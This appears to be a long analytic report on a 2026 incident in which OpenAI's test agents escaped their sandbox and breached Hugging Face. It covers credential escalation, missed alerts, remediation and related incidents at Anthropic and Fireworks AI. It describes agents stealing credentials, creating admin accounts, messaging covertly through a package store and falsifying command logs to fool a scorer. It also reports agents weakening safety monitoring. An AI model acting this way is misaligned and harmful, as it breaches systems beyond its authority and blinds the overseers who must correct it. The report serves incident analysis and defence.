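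Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had carried out the intrusion. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a technical timeline and examples of the agents' commands.

### What each credential opened

The agents got in by uploading datasets that caused Hugging Face's dataset-processing service to reveal its secrets and, later, to run their commands. The service consists of many workers, copies of a program that reads and converts users' datasets. The workers run on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one system. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), from a company that sells credential-security software, divides the escalation into twelve steps. By its count, the agents only had to read something in ten of them, and they never had to defeat a login check.

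The table shows the main steps on Saturday 11 July, with times from Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). The last column gives the least-privilege rule that Hugging Face's setup broke.

| Time (UTC) | Credential | What it opened | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | A worker's service account token | The cluster's control system, which the agents began to explore | Give a program no credential that its task doesn't require |
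| 17:33 | Temporary cloud credentials | Lists of networks, clusters and software stores in the cloud account | Don't let a program use the identity of the machine it runs on |
| 19:53 | A storage component's service account | Full control of machines, eventually 11 of them | Don't let a storage component start programs anywhere in the cluster |
| 19:59 | A database password with no expiry date | The dataset service's internal database | End access when the task ends |
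| 20:23 | Rights gained in the earlier steps | One stored object containing 136 production keys | Let each program read only its own keys |
| 21:23 | A key to the company's private network | Internal systems, through 181 device registrations over the whole campaign | Make a key for automated jobs work only on the machines that run them |
| 22:43 | A connector's shared credential | Administrator rights on several clusters | Give each cluster its own credential, with only the rights it needs |

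The 136 keys included both the network key and the connector's credential, so the last two steps depended on that one read. A data-plane log could have recorded the read as a single event, but an alert based on volume would have missed it.

The connector was an internal service for managing access to the clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly given it one credential for all of them and put the credential's identity in a group with unlimited administrator rights. According to Delinea, the agents gained control of two clusters within one second and then reached most of the others that accepted the credential. The agents also obtained a list of the clusters the connector served, which OpenAI puts at about 54 destinations.

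Hugging Face made two separate mistakes by sharing one credential across clusters and giving it full administrator rights. If each cluster had its own credential, a stolen one would have given access only to that cluster, even with full administrator rights. The agents could have looked around many clusters but changed little if the shared credential had carried only limited rights. Sharing the credential also hid which cluster's copy the caller had used.

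The agents also took a signing key for identity tokens. Forged tokens can sometimes be detected even when they are valid, as the State Department's alert in 2023 showed, because they may come from an unfamiliar program or place. Delinea therefore goes too far in arguing that detection has "nothing to work with" in such cases.

Some of Hugging Face's controls worked, denying 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had also made every destructive request to the cloud provider as a simulation, which tests whether an action would work without carrying it out. An intruder with the same access who wanted to delete things might have done much more damage.

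### The alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts, and the company credits this system with finding the intrusion. Correlating signals from several layers of monitoring exposed the compromise. But according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the system underestimated the attack's severity and did not page the on-call staff, so the company lost time.

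Summaries of the timeline disagree about how well the signals were correlated. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that they were never combined into one picture during the attack. Delinea reports that the system correlated them correctly but failed to escalate the result. Delinea's version fits better with Hugging Face's own first account. In both versions, the company had the evidence it needed, and more logging would not have helped.

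The agents did most of their work at the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. On 11 July, the agents took full control of a machine at 19:53 and read the 136 keys half an hour later. A responder paged at 19:53 would have had little chance of protecting the keys. But the agents did not use the connector for another two hours and twenty minutes, so the responder might have had time to cancel its credential or disconnect the dataset service.

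Faster paging helps only when the software rates a signal as serious, which it failed to do in this intrusion. ZenML reports that Hugging Face therefore also added critical-severity alerts for particular kinds of behaviour. These alerts follow fixed rules, so a model's error cannot lower their severity.

One such rule could have raised an alert at 17:33, when the agents used temporary cloud credentials from addresses outside Hugging Face, almost three hours before they read the 136 keys. There is rarely a good reason to use credentials outside the company when they were issued to a machine inside it, so the rule should produce few false alarms. Delinea notes that nothing along the agents' path checked where a credential was being used, and Hugging Face has since added a tool that does.

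*Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, reports that Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agents' requests over several days, but no one responded to the blocks. SIEM systems often class a blocked request as informational because the defence worked. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising the priority of blocked requests when their number jumps.

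That is sensible for internal systems, where hundreds of refusals in ten minutes are unusual. It is harder to apply to a public service that processes files from strangers, because many of those files will be broken or hostile. Hugging Face could reduce false alarms by looking for accounts whose requests fail repeatedly and then succeed in an unusual way.

An even earlier warning came to light after the summer. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts on Hugging Face and sent Hugging Face oddly formatted files as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he and other researchers thought this resembled probing for a way in, though they had no evidence that it had succeeded. He blamed OpenAI for not catching it. The files also passed through Hugging Face's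 own systems, but two misused accounts among all the users of a public site would have been much harder to spot than an intruder inside a cluster.

The agents again began with other people's credentials. According to OpenAI, one of them found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face on 10 July. A hosting company can search its public files for tokens it issued and cancel any it finds, but this fails if someone dismisses the search results, as happened at Microsoft.

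### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, reports 17,613 recovered actions. The investigators sorted them into about 6,280 "clusters" of related actions. The first action occurred at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut the agents' network access.

The daily totals that noze gives show how suddenly the intrusion accelerated:

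| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using the stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

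Most of these actions failed, and the important ones were rare. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* counts 56 that copied data out, about 0.3% of the total.

Hugging Face could not have reconstructed all of this from its own logs. The agents had worked from an outside sandbox, a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while working to stop the intrusion, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The investigators matched the commands in these logs with Hugging Face's records from its dataset-processing machines and programming interface, which showed what the commands had done.

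Victims rarely get an intruder's notes, and Hugging Face might not have got these if the agents had deleted them. The notes are also incomplete, because the count covers only the actions investigators could recover. OpenAI says agents from several separate test runs took part, so some of their activity may not have passed through this sandbox.

The investigators then had to work out which credentials the agents had taken. The agents had encrypted much of the stolen material, so a plain text search of the logs missed most of the exposed secrets. The investigators recovered the encryption key, which was scattered through the agents' own logs, and decoded the material. This revealed roughly four times as many secrets as the text search had, mostly identity tokens and tokens for Hugging Face's platform.

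Hugging Face replaced credentials throughout its systems, including those for clusters that the agents had not directly entered. If it had replaced only the credentials found in the first search, about three-quarters of the exposed ones would have kept working. Replacing credentials this widely is disruptive, but it is safer when investigators cannot be sure their list of exposed credentials is complete.

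### Why hosted AI models refused to help

Reading more than 17,000 log entries by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face used language models, which it says reduced the work to hours. It first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. According to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, whose safeguards treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one.

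The investigators had to submit real attack commands and stolen material for analysis. The providers' filters could not distinguish them from attackers, who could send the same commands, ask for the same help and claim to be investigating a break-in. But the refusals came when Hugging Face urgently needed to know which credentials to cancel.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from being sent to another company. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A small company may lack the hardware for this, and would benefit more from a way to prove to a provider in advance that its security team is legitimate.

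### What flow logs could rule out

The agents had read from the dataset service's internal database, so Hugging Face checked whether they had copied all of it. Network flow logs, which record how much data passes between machines but not its contents, showed no bulk extraction. The database's audit log also showed that the compromised machines had written nothing to the database during the intrusion.

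Suppose, for illustration, that a database holds 200 gigabytes and the flow logs show that it sent 40 megabytes to the compromised machines over the weekend. Nobody can have copied the whole database. But if each record takes up 200 bytes, 40 megabytes is enough for 200,000 records, and the flow logs would not show which ones.

This is consistent with OpenAI's account, in which a program the agents installed on the workers sent back a limited set of database results. "No bulk extraction" was therefore accurate, but some data had left. Operational details of searches were the only customer records there that Hugging Face found the agents had read.

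### Two accounts of what the agents took

OpenAI published its technical report in August, after matching credentials and other evidence had linked its investigation to Hugging Face's. The two companies' accounts overlap, but their figures are counts of different things.

| | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and clusters | The agents fully controlled 11 machines and reached most of the clusters that shared the connector's credential | The agents ran commands on 41 dataset workers, fully controlled at least one machine, gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and started a privileged program in another |
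| Customer data | They accessed five datasets that appeared to be related to the test, along with search records | They accessed limited private data, including dataset rows and a 731-megabyte file from a user's account |
| Source code | They accessed a small set of repositories and could change them, but no unauthorised change shipped | They downloaded four private repositories and changed one, but nobody merged the change |

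The figures of 11 and 41 are consistent, because one machine can run several workers. OpenAI's lower figure for machines under full control, "at least one", is a minimum. OpenAI could see what its agents had done and what the compromised workers had sent back to them, but it could not see Hugging Face's clusters directly.

Hugging Face had that view, along with its database and network records, but it could not see the agents' reasoning or most of what they had done at OpenAI. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it did not know which model was behind the attack. To Hugging Face, the attack looked like the work of a single autonomous system, but OpenAI later identified two models working across many test runs.

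Hugging Face and OpenAI also describe the use of the forged tokens differently, which is harder to explain. Delinea, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, says that investigators saw the tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI, which had the agents' records, gives a more serious account, in which an agent used a forged token to download the 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a related test of hacking ability, so it may be part of the five datasets that Hugging Face had already counted, but the two accounts of how the tokens were used would still differ.

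The accounts of what happened to the source code are easier to reconcile. OpenAI says the agents opened a draft change that triggered an automated test, and that the draft was later closed and its branch deleted. This is compatible with Hugging Face's finding that nothing unauthorised shipped, but, as Dubach points out, that finding does not establish how much the agents could have changed.

The agents stored some of the stolen material in public repositories on Hugging Face, so neither company's list of what they took fully describes who else could have obtained it. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored post by outside researchers in SC Media, describes two of these repositories. The researchers catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510, including live credentials and internal configuration. One temporary cloud credential was publicly available for at least three hours before it expired. A database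 credential had no expiry date, so it would work until somebody replaced it.

Anyone who came across these repositories could have downloaded the files without breaking into Hugging Face. Investigators would need logs of anonymous downloads to find out whether anyone did. Copies had also reached VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that Hugging Face uses, where subscribers could still retrieve them. Replacing the credentials made the stolen ones useless but could not make the configuration files secret again.

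Hugging Face corrected its public account as it learned more. It clarified that the recovered campaign had lasted four and a half days, but the agents had been inside its systems for only about two and a half. On 30 July, it also softened its description of the five datasets from answer keys to files with an apparent connection to the test.

At first, the only accounts of the intrusion came from the two companies. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later investigated on site without payment. JFrog, whose software the agents had used to get out of OpenAI's test environment, also published its own account. According to Breached.Company, the four accounts corroborate one another on the forensic evidence.

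### Repairs, and how to test them

Hugging Face closed both routes into the dataset service and rebuilt the compromised clusters from scratch. It also repaired most of the weaknesses that had let the agents spread:

- Workers can no longer obtain the cloud credentials of the machines they run on.
- Each cluster has its own connector credential, which works only there, and the connector no longer hands out a full list of clusters.
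- Stricter checks decide which programs may start on a cluster.
- More programs use short-lived identities in place of stored passwords and keys.

Delinea considers the first of these the most valuable because it would have stopped the attack early and required only a settings change. But it would not have protected the database password, which the agents could read from the worker itself. noze considers the connector more important because it turned a serious compromise of one service into control of many clusters. Hugging Face was right to fix both, since agents that can try thousands of routes may well get around a single barrier.

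None of these weaknesses was unusual, and a skilled person could also have exploited them. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". The agents went from running commands on one worker to administering several clusters in about thirteen hours. A company that waits until its next quarterly review to fix known weaknesses would be far too slow to stop an intruder like this.

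Hatagale suggests using the reconstructed attack to test other companies' defences. A security team would replay the actions in order and note the number of the first one to trigger an alert. By the end of Saturday 11 July, the attack had reached action 12,591 and the agents had the connector's credential, so a rule that first fired on Sunday would have been too late to protect the clusters. The team should also run the rule on an ordinary day's records to see whether it fires on legitimate dataset conversions.

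## OpenAI's research environment, May to July 2026

OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving in the company's research environment more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. They saw further signs on 27 June and 5 July, but OpenAI let its tests continue or soon restarted them. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI described these events in its August technical report.

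### One credential for many jobs

OpenAI ran its training and testing jobs in isolated containers, many of which had no direct internet access. The jobs installed software from an internal package store, and many shared a credential for it by design. Sharing a credential saves a developer from issuing a key to every short-lived job, of which there can be a great many. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one set of tests in July launched tens of thousands of agents.

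Sharing an account makes it harder to tell which job took a given action. An investigator could try to separate the jobs by network address, but short-lived containers often reuse addresses, so the investigator would also need a record of which job had which address at each moment.

Sharing a key also hides unusual behaviour. Suppose 20,000 jobs share one key and each makes 50 requests a day, for a total of a million. If one job makes 500 extra requests, its activity rises to eleven times its usual level, but the shared account's activity rises by only 0.05%, which no baseline would flag. Peer comparison doesn't help either, because there is only one account.

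A baseline can also include the misuse it is meant to help detect. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the agents came to use the store as a message board. The shared credential already allowed this, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. Software that learned the account's normal behaviour from June's log would have counted the messages as normal.

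A fixed rule that raised an alert on unexpected writes might have done better. Jobs that only install packages have little reason to write files to the store, and the first file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote there dates from 20 April, 82 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. An alert would not have identified the job, but it would have given someone a reason to investigate. OpenAI would have had to exclude the copies of public packages that such a store saves automatically.

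Cancelling a shared credential also cuts off every job that uses it. OpenAI removed the credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July. Two days later, agents started a second message board through a route that required no login, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Removing a shared credential therefore improves attribution only if each job gets its own credential and the store refuses anonymous requests.

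Investigators eventually attributed much of the activity from transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and commands. Wijk and colleagues estimated from the transcripts and the messages that about 1,200 agents had used the second board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Four warnings in eight weeks

| Date | What was on record | Who saw it | What they decided | What did not get through |
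|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | An internal team | OpenAI reports no decision | Incident leaders did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network respond | On-call responders | The test did not need to stop | Incident leaders still did not know about the board |
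| 5 July | An outage, an unauthorised account and changed settings in the package store | Incident responders | Rebuild the store, after which tests resumed | Incident leaders did not grasp the importance of the agents' communication |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls by the package store's roles | Security responders | Stop the tests and investigate | Nobody yet knew of the link to Hugging Face |

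The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board on 5 July, 40 days after the internal team had seen an agent using it. OpenAI does not name the team or explain why the observation did not reach them. OpenAI later said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A team used to that approach might have seen the agent's use of the board as something to study rather than an incident to report.

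On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit software flaws. They also found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to get through the network. The test's purpose did not authorise this use of the store, but knowing the source may have reassured the responders, since a port sweep looks normal in a hacking test. Google's investigator made a similar mistake when he accepted Ding's explanation for his uploads and closed the case.

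On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store and created two administrator accounts on it, nine minutes apart. Creating an account is a control-plane event, and few people have a reason to create an administrator account, so a simple alert on new ones could have revealed the takeover that night. Responders found it nine days later, and only because the agents' heavy activity had made the store unavailable.

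OpenAI took the store offline, kept its storage for the investigation and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after OpenAI had opened the incident. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

The rebuild had erased the message board but had not undone the board's effects on training. The model that later led the attack on Hugging Face had been in training while agents had the board and unauthorised internet access. Knowing this would have given leaders a much better reason to keep the tests paused, because agents that had learned to look for such routes would probably look for new ones.

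Restarting the tests on 7 July probably did more harm than letting one continue on 27 June. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to tests launched on or after 8 July. Stopping the earlier test would have prevented the attack only if it had also led OpenAI to investigate properly before starting more tests.

OpenAI reports no further alert for the next eleven days. During that time, its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent found another way out. On 13 July, agents used a forged administrator credential to list the store's users and permissions. At 12:03 on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged calls from the package store's roles to the part of the cloud system that manages accounts and permissions. A package store has a narrow job and little reason to make many such calls, so its normal behaviour is much easier to describe than that of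 thousands of research jobs.

### How OpenAI learned it was the source

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files that agents had stored in an account on another company's service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail.

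According to OpenAI's report, the matching credentials made a link possible. They did not prove one, because the agents had put stolen material in public places and a third party could have held the same keys. Hugging Face then said its own evidence contained the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account, which made the evidence for a link much stronger. Companies in this position can compare hashes of credentials instead of sending each other the keys.

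The discovery also depended on luck. According to OpenAI, the activity that set off the alert on 19 July was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken far longer to investigate. Hugging Face had the package store's name in its evidence, though, and might eventually have made the connection itself.

Reuters reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained it, contacted the FBI and gone public. OpenAI's timeline is consistent with this. According to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, OpenAI said that the Reuters account contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

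### What the agents reached inside OpenAI

On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster that supported OpenAI's research environments. OpenAI's timeline for that day shows that the alert came early enough to make a difference.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
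| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine in the cluster | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account in the package store | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete that administrator account | 12 hours 52 minutes |

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages. OpenAI says the activity did not affect customer data or its products.

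The 956 secrets came from a secrets manager and included master keys for the package store and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also mentions the sensor credentials. OpenAI reports that agents read these credentials, but does not report that they used them. A developer should still store such credentials separately, for the same reason that it keeps logs away from the administrators whose actions they record.

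The agents had stolen the credentials from an automated system for building and testing code. Such a system should need only the secrets for its own tasks, so an alert on any identity that reads more than a few dozen secrets in an hour could have caught the theft in progress. A decoy secret among the 956 would also have caught it.

Deleting the accounts did not keep agents out. In a separate test that day, agents running on another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to create a new administrator credential. As in the theft of US government email, the defenders had to deal with the key as well as the access gained with it. OpenAI began a full rebuild of the cluster and its storage.

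### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan includes a common minimum standard of monitoring for all its research environments. The standard covers identities and permissions, networks and control-plane activity, so it should help reveal new administrator accounts. The published description does not mention data-plane events such as writes to the package store, where the agents exchanged their messages. OpenAI has removed that store from the environment, but agents could exchange messages through any shared service that accepts files.

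New sensors on individual machines will monitor for programs that gain more privileges than they should have. These would be most useful against takeovers like the one on 19 July. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which act like decoy credentials, and automated tests to check that its controls still work. Tripwires suit a sealed test environment particularly well because an agent in a hacking test has no legitimate reason to touch OpenAI's own infrastructure.

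Another planned tool will let responders find and stop tests by type of job, agent or task. They need it because they cannot reliably stop jobs they have not listed. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that it had shut down every job using the family of models behind the attack, but staff found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

The plan does not mention giving each job its own identity. Rapid7, a security company, says teams testing agents need to control workload identity, credential scope and network limits. Without separate identities, better sensors may detect misuse sooner, but responders may still have to work out which of thousands of jobs to stop.

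The largest change is to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI now requires this for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, can use tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

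On 27 June, a test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule for severe alerts, it would stop unless they could show that the alert was wrong. Had the rule applied to the alert on 19 July, and had responders known which tests to pause, the two half-hour limits would have given them until 13:03 to act, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the secrets. But a response that took the full hour would have been too late to protect the production keys at Hugging Face.

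Monitoring also has to keep working when the agents it covers can change it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal safety monitoring during coding work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Whether the new monitoring would have given a day's warning

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, the company used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

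The timing is plausible. The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so a page more than a day earlier would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, they had reached the internet, started the second message board and taken control of an outside company's application. They also reasoned openly about what they were doing. In one example OpenAI published, an agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

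The claim rests on retrospective tests in which OpenAI ran its monitors on records of the incident. It had also used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. A detector usually does well on a case that its designers have studied. Canale's rules, for example, did far worse on types of attack he didn't know about when tuning them. OpenAI's result is good evidence that the monitors would catch a repetition of the July attack, but much weaker evidence that they would catch something new.

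Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, but their remit did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report, or examining the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the planned repairs.

In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some of their commands, though only on a small scale and apparently to fool the test's automated scorer. They did not seem inclined to alter their written reasoning, which is encouraging for monitoring that relies on it. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. The two findings may concern different copies of the record, but developers that rely on transcripts should check those transcripts against logs that agents cannot write to.

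OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. This matters in a hacking test, where agents that are following the rules routinely write about attacks. If 30,000 agents took part and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand as severe, staff would receive 30 false pages, which would take 15 hours to review at half an hour each. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a similar customer product, warns that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

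The alert of 27 June reached responders two weeks before the breach, and they correctly identified much of what was happening, but the breach still occurred. Even a correct alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, so the new rule on pausing tests may matter more than the monitor's accuracy.

### OpenAI's defence and the case against it

OpenAI argues in its defence that an unusual combination of events defeated precautions that had seemed adequate. It had tested the isolated environment, but agents linked several previously unknown flaws in another company's software. It had left out the safeguards it uses in its products because the tests were meant to measure the models' full hacking ability. Later experiments suggested that the setup used in ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

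Impossible tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI calls the combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents "rare and unexpected". This description is only partly convincing, because OpenAI had trained the leading model to be persistent and admits that it cannot easily ensure that every task in its enormous training runs is solvable. It should therefore expect persistent agents to meet impossible tasks again.

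OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company did act on early signs. Staff saw new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, paused access to it, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was concerned that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seemed to have detected its agents' intrusions as they happened. "It seems like they weren't even looking," he said, according to CTech.

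OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests. That is arguably worse than if nobody had been looking. OpenAI has partly conceded this criticism. Its technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says they "should" have.

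Critics also object that OpenAI disclosed too little. Outside researchers found that its agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known for weeks and had not disclosed it. According to Engadget, the company said it considered the episode similar to others it had already shared, and that developers lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. This is a fair description of the gap, but a company without a standard for reporting misalignment to outsiders may also lack one for reporting it to its own incident team. OpenAI is now writing rules for both internal and external reporting.

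ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, since its plan also includes training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents.

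### Anthropic's evaluation logs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. It began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before the review found it.

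Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped Anthropic find the problem earlier. Anthropic later clarified that it did have real-time monitoring. According to CTech, nobody had set it up to catch this problem because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests.

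The models had been told that they had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this too. A developer can easily test such a belief by setting an alert for any successful contact with an outside address. There should be almost no false alarms, because the environment should have no internet connection.

Anthropic later extended its search to 481 million transcripts and raised its count to four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its remedies include monitoring that can intervene while a test is running.

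Anthropic at first reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The quickest response came from PyPI, a public registry of software packages, whose automatic security checks removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude uploaded it. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

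## The October 2026 breaches at AI hosting companies

At least 14 companies that host AI development work reported security incidents in October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Developers use these companies' platforms to run and test models and to store the data and keys their jobs need. Google and Hugging Face held most of the logs they needed to investigate their own cases, but a platform's customer often has to ask the platform for logs, and the platform may have to ask the cloud provider whose machines it rents.

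A developer might send a dataset to a hosting company, along with a key that lets the training job read more data from an Amazon storage bucket. If a thief breaks into the host and copies the dataset, only the host can have a log of it. If the thief takes the key and uses it at Amazon, the log of that use belongs to the developer. If the thief got in through the host's cloud provider, the earliest traces may be in a log that neither the host nor the developer normally receives. Each company could therefore search its own records thoroughly and still miss most of what happened.

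### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders reached its customers' data twice in October.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks detects malicious use of its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder copies drivers' records belonging to Uber |
| 7–9 October | Fireworks notifies affected customers, and Uber hears on the 9th |
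| 9 October | Fireworks publishes a security bulletin |
| 23 October | Someone breaks into an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research and development machines |
| 24 October | Intruders reach those machines, and Fireworks detects them the same day |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion, which makes workplace software, about unauthorised access |

The internal credentials gave access to environment variables in customers' evaluation jobs. These are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys. Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or personal information. It later found that the intruders had reached billing and account details, as well as datasets and "incomplete models" from a limited number of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information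 on thousands of drivers*.

"Incomplete" could mean that the models were only partly trained or that only some of their files were copied. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes the models as partially created. A checkpoint from a half-finished training run may already work quite well, so its owner could have lost something valuable, whereas a finished model with a third of its pieces missing may be useless to a thief. A log of reads would show each customer which of the two had happened.

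On 24 October, intruders ran an unauthorised job on the development machines and reached more customer data. UNN puts the total at tens of thousands of files. Fireworks' response to the earlier theft included replacing credentials, removing unnecessary privileges and improving its logging, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026). These measures can't fully protect a company whose cloud provider is compromised, because whoever controls the underlying machines may not need the company's credentials.

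### What three customers could see

Uber, Notion and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, all lost data through Fireworks. They had different arrangements for who held that data, which affected what each company could find out for itself.

| Customer | Where the data was | Who could log the reads | How the customer learned of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Cloud storage overseen by Uber's security team | Uber | Fireworks notified it on 9 October |
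| Cursor | A read-only bucket that Cursor shared with Fireworks | Cursor | Its own monitoring detected unusual activity |
| Notion | Files in Fireworks' environment | Fireworks and its cloud provider | Fireworks notified it on 2 November |

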